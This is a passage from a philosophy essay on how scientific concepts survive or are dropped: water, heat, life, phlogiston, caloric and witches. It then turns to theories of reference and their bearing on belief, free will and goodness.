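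So Black's successors had two quantities where people had once had a single notion, and neither matches it exactly. On a cold morning, for example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because it draws heat out of the hand faster. Physicists later gave up more of the old notion, including the idea that bodies contain heat. They now say that a hot kettle contains internal energy, and use "heat" for energy passing from one thing to another because of a difference in temperature.

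They came to explain both quantities by the motion of molecules. In an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to the molecules' mean kinetic energy, but Needham stresses that this does not define temperature in general. Radiation has a temperature without consisting of molecules, and a system's absolute temperature can be negative under special conditions, whereas kinetic energy cannot. In all these cases, a principle of thermodynamics equates temperature with the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy. He says that statistical mechanics assumes this principle rather than deriving it.

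The everyday concept of heat was revised and also mildly fragmented, into temperature and heat. The fragmentation was mild because the two are closely related, unlike the different kinds of emotion, which Griffiths thought had little to do with one another. Except during melting, boiling and similar changes, we can use a body's mass, material and rise in temperature to calculate how much heat it has taken in. That is probably why people can still talk about heat in the kitchen without saying which of the two they mean.

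### Life without a vital force

Vitalists held that living things depend on something that nonliving matter lacks. In the early eighteenth century the physician Georg Ernst Stahl thought that a soul kept the body from decaying. A century later, many chemists believed that only living bodies could produce organic compounds. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg and found that each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He could think of no machine that would become two whole machines when cut in half, so he concluded that something nonmechanical, which he called entelechy, directs development.

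Biochemists and physiologists showed that the processes vitalists had attributed to this extra ingredient could be explained without it. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using an animal, though vitalism continued long afterwards. Pasteur had thought that only living cells could carry out fermentation, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from ground-up yeast turned sugar into alcohol on its own. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they gave off closely matched the energy in their food. Later biologists explained Driesch's larvae by the full set of genes in each cell and the chemical signals between cells.

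Biologists dropped the vital force but kept the concept of life. Vitalists had introduced the force to explain what living things do, such as grow, heal and reproduce, and the failure of that explanation gave no reason to doubt that living things do them. People did have to give up the belief that there is a sharp natural boundary between living and nonliving matter.

Scientists have never agreed on how to define life. In the 1990s a NASA committee adopted a working definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The evolution requirement is difficult to apply to a single animal, because only populations evolve, and a mule is alive but usually can't even reproduce. "Self-sustaining" is difficult too, since every parasite depends on a host. In 2025 Ryo Harada and colleagues described a microbe, *Sukunaarchaeum*, whose tiny genome contains the instructions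 for copying and reading its own genes but almost none for metabolism. It is a cell, but it seems to live much as a virus does, and the NASA definition does not clearly include or exclude it.

Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argued in *Defining "Life"* (2002) that it is a mistake to try to define life at this stage, because a definition can only spell out what people already mean by a word. Before chemists knew about molecules, they could have defined water only by features such as being wet and clear. Nitric acid shares those features, and alchemists called it "strong water". Cleland and Chyba argued that biologists need a general theory of living systems, which is hard to build because all known organisms descend from a common ancestor and so amount to a single example.

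Edouard Machery was less hopeful in *Why I Stopped Worrying about the Definition of Life* (2012). He argued that attempts to define the everyday concept of life will fail, because psychologists have found that everyday concepts mostly do not work by definitions. He also argued that evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and researchers on artificial life will each define a scientific concept of life differently, with no principled way to choose between their definitions. Cleland and Chyba think there may be one underlying kind to discover, as there was with water, whereas Machery sees no reason why the sciences should converge on one. Finding a second, independent origin of life would help to settle this, though biologists manage without a definition in the meantime.

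### Candidate causes of survival

These cases suggest four features that might help a concept survive:

| Feature | Water | Heat | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had contact with samples | Yes | Only with hot and cold things | Yes |
| The samples share an underlying structure | Roughly | Yes for temperature, through a law about energy and entropy | Known organisms do, by descent |
| The concept had many independent uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
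| Its role was not tied to the false theory | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Water is the best evidence that samples matter. Chemists could be wrong about almost everything to do with its composition and still correct themselves by testing the water again. Heat shows that the samples need not be of the thing itself. Nobody could collect a sample of heat, so Black had to use the behaviour of water, ice and mercury to work out how much heat had moved.

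Water also best supports the idea that a shared structure matters, provided the structure can be as untidy as Needham describes. But a known structure cannot be necessary. People classified things as living for centuries before anyone had heard of DNA, and most biologists would not rule out calling something alive just because it lacked DNA.

Water, heat and life each had many uses that did not depend on one another. Cooks, doctors and metalworkers all needed to talk about heat, and none of them had reason to stop because of a mistake in the theory of melting. The Italian laypeople's ratings are more direct evidence, since the raters judged how typical a kind of water was by its place in human life.

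Life is the clearest example of a concept whose role was not tied to the false theory, because we can compare it with the vital force, a concept from the same subject. An observer could have looked for this independence before knowing which concepts would survive, though it is easy to claim in hindsight. In 1850 vitalists and their opponents agreed that dogs are alive and stones are not, but they could not agree on a single case of a vital force at work.

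## Phlogiston, caloric and witches: concepts that were dropped

Scientists introduced phlogiston and caloric, like the vital force, to explain things that everyone could see or feel, and dropped these concepts when they had better explanations. Belief in witches was different, because villagers and judges shared it with scholars, and because calling someone a witch was an accusation.

### Phlogiston and the problem of weight

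Stahl, the physician who thought that a soul kept the body from decaying, also developed the theory of phlogiston. He held that anything that can burn contains phlogiston and releases it when it burns. Charcoal leaves hardly any ash, so it seemed to be nearly pure phlogiston. In Stahl's theory, a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powder called its calx, and it rusted by slowly losing its phlogiston. When smelters heated ore with charcoal, phlogiston was supposed to pass from the charcoal into the ore and turn it into metal.

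Priestley extended the theory to air. A candle in a closed jar goes out before its wax is used up, and he thought this was because air can absorb only so much phlogiston. He thought animals suffocated in a closed jar for the same reason, since they gave off phlogiston when they breathed. In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury and collected the gas we now call oxygen, which by his test was four or five times as good as ordinary air. He called it dephlogisticated air because it seemed able to absorb so much phlogiston.

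The theory also made a successful prediction. By 1783 Priestley believed that hydrogen was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in hydrogen should turn into metal. When he focused sunlight on lead calx in a jar of hydrogen, the calx turned into lead and the hydrogen disappeared.

The best-known problem was weight. Burning 24 grams of magnesium leaves about 40 grams of ash, although the metal has supposedly lost phlogiston. Lavoisier learned in 1772 that metals gain weight when burned. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston has negative weight, but most took the more sensible view that the metal loses phlogiston and also absorbs something heavier from the air. Lavoisier held that view too at first, then realised that absorption alone could explain his results.

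| | Phlogiston theory | Lavoisier's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | It releases phlogiston | It combines with oxygen |
| Iron rusts | It loses phlogiston | It combines with oxygen |
| Charcoal turns ore into metal | It gives the ore phlogiston | It takes oxygen from the ore |
| An animal breathes | It releases phlogiston | It uses up oxygen |
| A candle goes out in a jar | The air is full of phlogiston | The air has too little oxygen left |

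Lavoisier could explain Priestley's lead as well. The calx gave up its oxygen, which combined with the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had not noticed any water because he had done the experiment over a basin of it. When he repeated it over mercury, water appeared.

In 1785 Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings and weighed everything before and after. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen, which impressed many of the chemists watching. Both figures were wrong in the second decimal place. The modern values are about 0.888 and 0.112.

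### How chemists made up their minds

Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that none of this settled the matter by itself. Cavendish thought that oxygen was water lacking phlogiston, and he could also explain the water in Priestley's experiment. On his theory, adding oxygen to a body was equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water. He concluded in 1784 that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which theory was right, and kept phlogiston.

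Lavoisier's theory had faults of its own. He believed that oxygen made acids acidic, so he gave it a name that means "acid-former". He also thought that the heat of a flame came from oxygen gas, which released caloric as it combined with the fuel. But gunpowder burns well without air, using oxygen that is part of a solid. Chang finds it hard to say which theory fitted the evidence better.

Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that chemists also had good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. In 1790 and 1791, several German chemists reported that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen, and said that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water. In 1793, Sigismund Hermbstädt heated fresh calx, some of it supplied by his opponents, in Berlin before more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students. Each time he obtained oxygen, and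 its weight matched what the calx had lost. Resistance in Germany collapsed within months. For chemists who could not repeat every experiment, this was a reason to believe Lavoisier's other reports too.

Chang and Kusch also disagree about how many chemists resisted Lavoisier's system. Chang lists about two dozen who rejected it or accepted only parts of it. Kusch points out that three of them had died by 1786. He cites a count of authors in France in which 45 had accepted Lavoisier's main ideas by 1789, another 24 did so in the 1790s, and only 6 continued to resist.

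Chemists did not return to phlogiston after Lavoisier was executed in 1794, or after Humphry Davy refuted Lavoisier's theory of acids. Chang's explanation is that they had come to think of substances as combinations of building blocks, each with its own weight. Phlogiston belonged to an older chemistry in which certain substances gave others their characteristic properties, such as the ability to burn. Kusch objects that this change was largely Lavoisier's own work, so it cannot explain why chemists adopted his theory in the first place. It might still explain why they did not go back to phlogiston later.

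### What phlogiston theory got right

No single thing has replaced phlogiston. Chemists now attribute the weight of the ash to oxygen and the heat of the flame to the energy released when atoms form new bonds. They classify burning, rusting and respiration as oxidation, which they define as a loss of electrons, so a rusting metal does give something up, as the phlogiston theory claimed. Oxidation can happen without oxygen, as when sodium burns in chlorine.

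The philosopher James Ladyman argued in 2011 that phlogiston theory had captured some of the real causal structure of the world. Burning, rusting and breathing are processes of the same kind, and smelting reverses rusting. Someone who tracks phlogiston lost and gained will get these relations right while being wrong about what moves from one body to another. This helps explain how Priestley could predict what would happen to the lead.

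Chang, who thinks that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early, goes further. He suggests that if they had kept it, they might have made faster progress on chemical energy and discovered the electron sooner. Kusch answers that they had no single phlogiston theory to keep. Chang mostly has in mind a weightless fluid, but Kirwan, and for a time Cavendish, took phlogiston to be hydrogen, which they could weigh. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the supposed links between phlogiston and electricity, adopted Lavoisier's system in 1785 because he found it more useful for that research. Kusch seems to be right. Chemists in 1785 had no way to pick out the most promising version of phlogiston, which is easy to do only now that we know about electrons. Ladyman's more modest claim does not depend on what chemists might have discovered if they had kept phlogiston.

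### Caloric and the speed of sound

Caloric was part of the theory that replaced phlogiston. Lavoisier put it in his table of elements and discussed it in the first chapter of his textbook. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, describe it as an elastic, weightless fluid whose particles repelled one another but were attracted to ordinary matter. In this theory, a heated body expanded because the caloric particles it had taken in pushed one another apart. Black explained latent heat as caloric that had combined with the particles of water. Votsis and Schurz consider his explanation ad hoc, since he could not say how this combination kept the caloric from affecting a thermometer.

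The theory's most impressive success concerned sound. Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air as the square root of the pressure divided by the density. At 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure, the pressure is 101,300 pascals and the density is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, so his formula gives about 280 metres per second, while the measured speed is about 331 metres per second.

Newton's formula assumes that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. If so, squeezing the air into 1 per cent less space raises its pressure by 1 per cent. In 1816 Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, argued that the air also gets warmer. With modern figures, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

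1. Suppose it takes 1 unit of caloric to warm some air by one degree in a sealed, rigid container.
2. If the air is free to expand, it takes about 1.4 units. One unit raises the temperature, and the other 0.4 becomes latent as the air expands.
3. Now squeeze the air back to its original volume, too quickly for any caloric to escape. The latent 0.4 units come out again and warm the air by another 0.4 of a degree.
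4. Near 0 °C, air that warms by one degree expands by 1/273 of its volume. So squeezing it by 1/273 warms it by 0.4 of a degree, which adds 0.4/273 to its pressure.
5. Squeezing air by 1 per cent therefore raises its pressure by 1.4 per cent, so air is 1.4 times as stiff as Newton assumed.

The speed of sound depends on the square root of the stiffness. The square root of 1.4 is about 1.183, and 280 × 1.183 is about 331 metres per second.

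Laplace used other physicists' measurements of the heat that air gives off, which implied a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.4, and calculated a speed of about 345 metres per second at 6 °C. Newton's formula gave 282, and members of the French Academy had measured 337. Laplace noted that the measured speed implied a ratio of 1.4254, and suggested that measuring the speed of sound might be the most accurate way to find the ratio.

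Physicists now say that the work of compressing the air becomes energy of its molecules, and that the air releases no hidden fluid. The arithmetic still works because it needs only the two quantities of heat and the assumption that no heat escapes during a vibration. Votsis and Schurz find a similar pattern in the explanation of expansion. In caloric theory, more caloric meant stronger repulsion and a larger volume, just as more molecular energy now means higher pressure and a larger volume. They conclude that caloric theory was right about some relations between unobservable things, though wrong about what those things were.

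In 1816, someone who expected successful concepts to survive would probably have predicted that caloric would last, because it had just helped to correct an error of Newton's that was more than a century old.

Physicists already knew of problems with caloric. Bodies do not get heavier when they warm up. Black admitted that this was a strong objection, and others answered it by supposing that caloric was weightless. Friction was harder to explain. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that a blunt drill boring into a cannon went on producing heat for as long as horses turned it, although a piece of metal could hardly contain an endless supply of fluid. Most physicists kept caloric anyway, because the rival theory that heat is motion was still undeveloped. Caloric theorists held that the total quantity of caloric never changes. But in the 1840s James Joule found that a given amount of work always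 produces the same amount of heat, and physicists soon accepted that steam engines use heat up. They concluded that energy is conserved and heat is not, and by the middle of the century they were abandoning caloric.

### Why oxygen survived

In a 2011 paper Chang asked why some objects of scientific study persist through drastic changes of theory while others go extinct. Oxygen persisted, although Lavoisier thought that it was the source of acidity and that oxygen gas was a compound containing caloric. Davy argued that hydrochloric acid contains hydrogen and chlorine but no oxygen, and later physicists gave up caloric. Chemists said that Lavoisier had been wrong about oxygen, but they could have said that his oxygen did not exist and that they had discovered another substance. Chang thinks that scientists have often made such decisions carelessly, and that the outcomes were partly contingent.

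Myrvold (2019) argues in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this* that keeping a scientific term can hide a radical change of theory, while dropping one can hide how much of the old theory remains. Caloric is one of his examples. If physicists had gone on using the word for thermal energy, we might now say that Lavoisier was right that caloric exists but wrong that it is a fluid.

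But keeping the word "oxygen" was less arbitrary than dropping "caloric". When the theory of acids failed, chemists still had jars of a gas in which candles burned brightly, and they knew what weight of it combined with a given weight of metal. They had the same kind of contact with it as with water. Chemists who equated phlogiston with hydrogen had samples too, and they might have kept "phlogiston" as a name for that gas. But they would have had to give up the claim that metals contain phlogiston and lose it when they rust, and explaining such changes was the reason for believing in phlogiston. (Whether the word ever referred to anything is a separate question.) Chemists could still use oxygen to explain burning and rusting after Davy's discovery about acids.

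### Fire and warmth

Theorists posited phlogiston and caloric to explain what people already described with everyday concepts such as fire and warmth. When chemists gave up phlogiston and physicists gave up caloric, people still believed in fire and warmth, but the everyday concepts did change. For example, people no longer think that fire is an element or that the sun is a fire.

Sometimes an everyday word could replace the dropped term. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel detected invisible heating rays from the sun, now called infrared, and described them as rays of caloric. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised him to write "radiant heat" instead, because Banks expected the French system of chemistry to collapse. Herschel, who did not need the idea of a caloric fluid to describe his finding, agreed at once and said that the phrase "expresses my meaning extremely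 well".

Harm looks more like fire than like phlogiston in this respect. A parent who sees a child's burnt hand does not posit harm to explain the burn. So the fact that scientists dropped phlogiston and caloric gives us little reason to expect a deeper theory to eliminate the concept of harm. But an everyday concept can still refer to nothing, as the concept of a witch did.

### Witches

*Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) defines witchcraft as an ability of certain people to intentionally harm others by supernatural means. European theologians added a pact with the devil, but villagers could suspect a neighbour of cursing their child or cow without relying on that theology.

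Courts convicted real people of witchcraft, and some of them did mutter curses. But it seems wrong to say they were witches without magical powers, because the power to do harm by magic was what made someone a witch. Nobody had that power, and nothing else came close to fitting the concept. Planets, by contrast, existed even though they did not circle the earth as people had believed.

Judges often stopped convicting people of witchcraft while they still believed in witches. In 1611 and 1612 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías questioned about 1,800 people in and around Navarre, most of them children, who had confessed to witchcraft. He found no evidence that the events they described had happened. The Inquisition responded in 1614 with rules of evidence that made convictions much harder. In Massachusetts, the Salem court hanged 19 people in 1692, partly because witnesses said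 that the spirits of the accused had attacked them. In 1693 a new court refused to rely on such testimony. It acquitted nearly everyone, and the governor reprieved the few it convicted.

Disbelief in witchcraft became respectable more slowly. In 1736 the British Parliament repealed the laws against witchcraft and made it a crime to pretend to have magical powers. By then many educated people found it more likely that a witness was lying, frightened or ill than that a neighbour had killed by magic. Doctors still could not explain most of the deaths blamed on witches, since the germ theory of disease was more than a century away. Physicists kept caloric until they had a good replacement, but judges and legislators gave up witches without one, because they saw how weak the evidence was in case after case.

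Many people still believe in witchcraft. Gershman combined surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2008 and 2017, with more than 140,000 respondents in 95 countries and territories. Interviewers asked whether people believed "in the evil eye, or that certain people can cast curses or spells" that make bad things happen to someone. Over 40 per cent said yes, with national figures ranging from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. Gershman estimates that these countries alone contain close to a billion believers. The surveys left out China and India, and the mention of the evil eye makes the answers harder to interpret, since someone can believe in that without believing in spells.

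Schooling explains only a little of the variation in witchcraft belief. Within countries, people educated beyond secondary school were about 7 percentage points less likely to believe in witchcraft than people with primary schooling or less. The gap between neighbouring countries can be far larger. Gershman told Newsweek that 80 per cent of people in Tanzania believed in it, compared with 24 per cent in Kenya.

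Belief in witchcraft is also more common where courts and governments work badly. This fits an old idea in anthropology that fear of witches, and of being accused of witchcraft, makes people follow social rules when official institutions fail to enforce them. The surveys cannot show whether weak institutions encourage the belief or the belief weakens institutions. But if the idea is right, a concept can stay in use for centuries because it is useful to a community, even though it refers to nothing. Their many uses may also have helped the concepts of water, heat and life to survive, but usefulness alone does not show that a concept, including fairness, refers to something real.

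The concept of a witch usually carried a condemnation as well, though this varies from place to place. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* reports that Mauritians mostly disapprove of witchcraft but also believe that its practitioners can heal people and bring good luck. In Europe, the condemnation did not depend on the existence of witches, since believers and sceptics agreed that it was wicked to kill a neighbour's child and disagreed about whether anyone had done it with a curse. Both sides already had the concept of harm, which is part of Gershman's definition of witchcraft, and sceptics could use it to condemn the trials. After 1736, Parliament still punished people who claimed magical powers, but now for deceiving their customers.

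## When a word still refers although the theory behind it was false

Lavoisier was wrong about acids and caloric, but "oxygen" referred to a real gas. People who wrote about witches were wrong too, and "witch" referred to nobody. Many philosophers have hoped that a theory of reference, a general account of what connects words to things, would explain this difference. We might then also use it to decide harder cases, such as belief, free will and moral goodness.

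### Words that refer to whatever fits

The eliminativist argues that there are no beliefs because folk psychology is false, but this inference needs another premise. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, shows how a theory of reference could supply it. On such a theory, if nothing comes close to fitting what a theory says, its theoretical terms refer to nothing.

Stich, who once defended the argument, thought Lewis had supplied this premise. In 1972 Lewis explained his view with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners understand the three letters only through the story. If they later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, they conclude that X was Plum, Y was Peacock and Z was Mustard. If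 nobody did anything of the kind, the letters refer to nobody.

Lewis treated a scientific theory the same way. We write the theory as one long sentence, T(t), where t is the new term, and replace t with a variable to get T(x). T(x) is a description, and t refers to the one thing that satisfies it. If the theory has several new terms, we replace them all at once, as with X, Y and Z.

Taken strictly, this rule would make "X" name nobody if the detective had got one date wrong. Lewis therefore allowed a term to refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it comes near enough. For everyday mental terms, he suggested requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. If there were three platitudes, A, B and C, and "most" meant two, the referent would have to satisfy:

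(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Philosophers call theories of this kind descriptive. Lewis's version sensibly implies that Lavoisier's word "oxygen" referred to the gas in his jars. Lavoisier said that oxygen combines with burning bodies, adds weight to metals, keeps animals alive and makes acids acidic, and the gas does all of these except the last.

Phlogiston is a less clear case. No single substance does everything phlogiston was supposed to do, but someone could argue that electrons come close enough, since metals lose them when they rust. Lewis did not say how close is close enough, or which platitudes count for more, so two people could accept his theory, agree on all the chemistry, and still disagree about whether "phlogiston" referred to anything.

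### Words that refer through samples

On the rival causal-historical view of Kripke and Putnam, someone introduces a word for a particular thing or kind, often by pointing at samples. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones, and it keeps referring to the same thing or kind however wrong their beliefs about it are. Kripke imagined us discovering that tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion had fooled everyone. We would then say that we had been wrong about tigers, not that tigers didn't exist.

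Lycan was willing to give up much of folk psychology but keep beliefs because he held that a word can still refer when the theory behind it is false. He expected "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing state that has only a few of the properties people attribute to beliefs. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) points out that philosophers who agree that folk psychology is badly wrong can reach opposite conclusions about whether beliefs exist because they hold different theories of reference.

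On the causal-historical view, a word can refer even if the theory behind it was false, but the view may let too many words refer. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, imagines Johann Becher, a forerunner of Stahl, pointing at some rust and some smoke and calling both "phlogiston". McCormick thinks Becher would have named nothing, because he was pointing at two different reactions involving oxygen. But rusting and burning are both oxidation, so we could equally say that he had named oxidation, or oxygen. By the same reasoning, a villager who used "curse" for whatever was killing the cows might have named a bacterium.

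To avoid such results, many defenders of the view say that a description helps determine what a word refers to when it is introduced. They need a description anyway, since someone who points at a glass of water is also pointing at a liquid, a drink and some hydrogen. But then we have to ask again how much of the description must be true for the word to refer.

In 1978 Philip Kitcher proposed that a scientific term can refer in different ways on different occasions. His main example was Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". When Priestley used the phrase to mean air with its phlogiston removed, it referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston to remove. But Priestley also put a mouse into a jar of the gas and reported that it lived for half an hour, about twice as long as he expected in ordinary air. He breathed some of the gas himself and said his chest felt light afterwards. In these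 reports, Kitcher argued, Priestley was talking about the gas in front of him, so the phrase referred to oxygen.

This account explains how Priestley could make true discoveries about oxygen while using the terms of a false theory. Its weakness is that Priestley thought he was talking about the same thing throughout. We sort his statements into two groups partly because we already know which ones the modern theory can preserve.

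### Did the catoblepas exist?

In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue that, much as Kitcher thought, ordinary kind terms such as "water" and "tiger" have a descriptive reading in some conversations and a causal-historical one in others. Their experiments used the catoblepas, an animal that early writers described as having a bull's head, scales on its back and a deadly gaze. Participants read that researchers now trace these descriptions to encounters with wildebeests.

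In one experiment, participants said whether catoblepas were more like rabbits, which exist, or goblins, which do not. Those who had first read a neutral passage about triceratops tended to say that catoblepas did not exist. Participants gave this answer significantly less often if they had first read about scientists who had badly misunderstood triceratops, for instance by taking it for a bison. In other experiments, participants agreed more strongly that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeests than that catoblepas exist. They also tended to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeests" but reject "Wildebeests are catoblepas". In a final version, which put more stress on the word's causal history, the same people agreed that catoblepas are wildebeests and denied that catoblepas exist. Nichols and his co-authors think some of these sentences prompt a reading on which "catoblepas" refers to wildebeests,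 and others a reading on which it refers to nothing.

Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped that a better test would favour the causal-historical view. They rewrote the story so that medieval biologists had seen the wildebeests themselves, and removed the deadly gaze. They then asked different groups different questions:

| Task | Answers that treated catoblepas as real |
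|---|---|
| Say what textbooks on the history of science should say about them | 30 of 53 clear answers (57%) |
| True or false: they were real animals, falsely described | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| True or false: they did not really exist | 7 of 40 (18%) |

So most people accepted whichever statement they were shown. Another 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, and half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. One participant in the textbook group wrote that the animals were really wildebeests, so there was no such thing as a catoblepas.

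These answers may not show that the word is ambiguous, because people who know that a word has two meanings can usually say so. The participants who judged a single statement rated their confidence at over 8 out of 10 on average, and those who contradicted themselves did not explain the contradiction by calling the word ambiguous. A 2009 study by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" about a substance, and only 17 per cent did. As already described, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* also found no support for two readings.

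James Genone and Tania Lombrozo suggested in 2012 that, when people judge what a word refers to, they may weigh both how speakers describe the thing and where their word for it came from. They asked participants whether two speakers who used the invented word "tyleritis" were thinking about the same disease. When the speakers' descriptions of the disease and the origins of their words both matched, 98 per cent said yes, and when neither matched, 2 per cent did. When only the origin matched, 44 per cent said yes, and when only the description matched, 53 per cent did. People who said yes in one of these mixed cases were not especially likely to say no in the other, so the participants had not simply divided into those who judged by description and those who judged by origin.

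Devitt and Porter conclude that kind terms probably don't all work the same way. They also suspect that experiments with unfamiliar words and fantastic stories, including their own, are poor tests. That seems right. But the participants knew everything relevant about the wildebeests and the old descriptions, and they still disagreed about whether catoblepas existed. They had no further fact about animals to discover, and little depended on the answer.

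### Free will

Whether free will exists matters more, because many people think that nobody can deserve punishment without it. Shaun Nichols, who co-wrote the paper on the catoblepas experiments, has applied the idea of two readings to this dispute. *Free will eliminativism* (Caruso, 2015) explains Nichols's starting point. Most people in experiments say that nobody would have free will in a deterministic universe, in which earlier events completely settle what happens next. They also believe that their own choices are not determined. Nichols assumes for the sake of argument that this second belief is false, which would mean that the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious error.

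The philosopher Galen Strawson concludes that there is no free will, while Manuel Vargas concludes that free will is not what we thought it was. Nichols holds that both can be right because they read the term "free will" differently. Strawson uses the descriptive reading, and nothing fits the description. Vargas uses the causal-historical reading, on which the term refers to some real ability that people have misunderstood. Neither reading is a mistake, so Nichols thinks practical interests may help us choose between them.

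Caruso replies that free will does not exist on either reading. If the term got its reference from samples, Caruso argues, the samples were experiences of acting freely. People using a Ouija board move the pointer without feeling that they are doing so. If all our actions felt like that, we would probably never have come up with the term "free will", even if we still acted on goals and intentions. The ability to respond to reasons seems too narrow to be what people long ago had in mind. Practices of blame vary too much to supply a common sample, since some honour cultures punish people for what their relatives did. When we experience ourselves as acting freely, our choices seem undetermined. If they are in fact determined, the experience is an illusion and the term refers to nothing.

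McCormick objects that this brings a description back in. If samples fix what a word refers to, it doesn't matter that people misunderstood the samples. People who watched the sun seem to sink thought it was moving, for example, but "sunset" still refers to something that happens every evening. McCormick adds that even if the first attempt to name free will failed, people could later have attached the term to the nearest real ability.

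McCormick also rejects Nichols's idea that both sides are right, using the example of a healer called Anne whom villagers accuse of witchcraft. A friend, using "witch" to mean someone who has a pact with Satan, says there are no witches. A scholar who wants to learn about herbal medicine uses the word to mean someone with Anne's kind of knowledge, and says there are witches and Anne is one. If "witch" had two readings, both remarks could be true, but the scholar's could get Anne killed. McCormick thinks everyone there should use the friend's reading, because saving innocent people matters more than learning about herbs.

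McCormick argues that for free will, the more important interest favours keeping the term. At an imagined war crimes trial, a mother whose child died in an air strike says that the man who ordered it acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers reply that nobody has the kind of freedom that would make punishment deserved. McCormick would side with the mother, because excusing the man would be a further insult to her.

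This may be a good reason to go on saying "he acted freely", but it cannot show that he deserves to suffer. If deserved punishment requires undetermined choices, the lawyers can make the same argument without the phrase "free will". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Bound*, the book in which Nichols develops his view, makes the related complaint that he would keep most of our practices of blame and punishment on either reading, so having two readings affects how we talk more than what we do.

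### Should a theory of reference decide what exists?

Mallon and colleagues think that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. Philosophers test such theories mainly against intuitions about cases, and these intuitions vary. In Kripke's best-known case, a man called Schmidt proves a famous theorem, and his friend Gödel steals the manuscript and takes the credit. The only thing most people have heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. Kripke thought that when these people say "Gödel", they are obviously talking about the thief, not the man who proved the theorem.

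In 2004 the same four philosophers reported putting such cases to students in the United States and Hong Kong. In each case most of the Americans agreed with Kripke and most of the Hong Kong students did not, but large minorities in both groups answered the other way, up to 45 per cent among the Americans.

If what a word refers to depends on the speaker's own intuitions about reference, then "beliefs exist" could be true when one person says it and false when another does, just as "it's raining" can be true in New York and false in Paris. Hardly anyone knows their own intuitions about every relevant case, let alone their neighbour's, so we would often be unable to tell whether two people arguing about whether beliefs exist disagreed at all. Mallon and colleagues consider this absurd.

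Answers in the experiment depend partly on how the question is worded. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found that 39 per cent of their participants chose the thief when asked the original question, 22 per cent when the question stressed what the speaker knew, and 57 per cent when it stressed what the narrator knew. Later studies with clearer questions still found cultural differences. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2012) argues that the Gödel case does not decide between the two theories. The case is also about a name, so conclusions drawn from it may not apply to "belief" and "harm", which are not names.

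Cohnitz defends arguments from reference in principle. He holds that they are valid once we state all their premises, that differences in people's intuitions do not undermine them in general, and that nobody seems to have made the bad versions that the critics attack. His defense does not settle how anyone could know which theory of reference is correct.

In *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, Pinder (2017) points out that even if every criticism of the Gödel experiment were right, nobody would yet have justified a theory of reference. He proposes to justify one by explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful for some purpose. Temperature, for example, is a more exact replacement for warmth. Someone who argues that there are no beliefs could defend a particular explication of belief and use it to justify the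 theory of reference that the argument needs.

This is probably the best available defence, but it makes the conclusion depend on a purpose, much as Nichols does. Scientists who want to predict behaviour can often agree on what would make a concept useful, but people who disagree about fairness may well disagree about what they want the concept for.

All this suggests that theories of reference have a limited role. People didn't need one to discover that old women could not kill cows by cursing them. Such theories matter most when something real fits part of the old description, and even then they leave much for us to decide.

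### "Good" on another planet

In 1988 Richard Boyd proposed that "good" refers in much the same way as "water". On his account, a word refers to a property if that property regulates how people use the word, so that what they say about the property tends to become more accurate over time. Boyd suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, health and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another. People learn what meets their needs partly by trying different ways of living, and they revise their opinions about what is good.

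If Boyd is right, people could have been badly wrong about goodness while still talking about it, and some common moral beliefs might turn out to be prejudices. A better account of human needs could then correct the concept of good without eliminating it.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth. Suppose a property described by a consequentialist theory regulates moral words on Earth, so that right actions are roughly those with the best results. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "good" and "right" to decide what to do and to praise and criticise one another. But they are somewhat more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, and a different property, described by a theory of strict duties, regulates their moral words.

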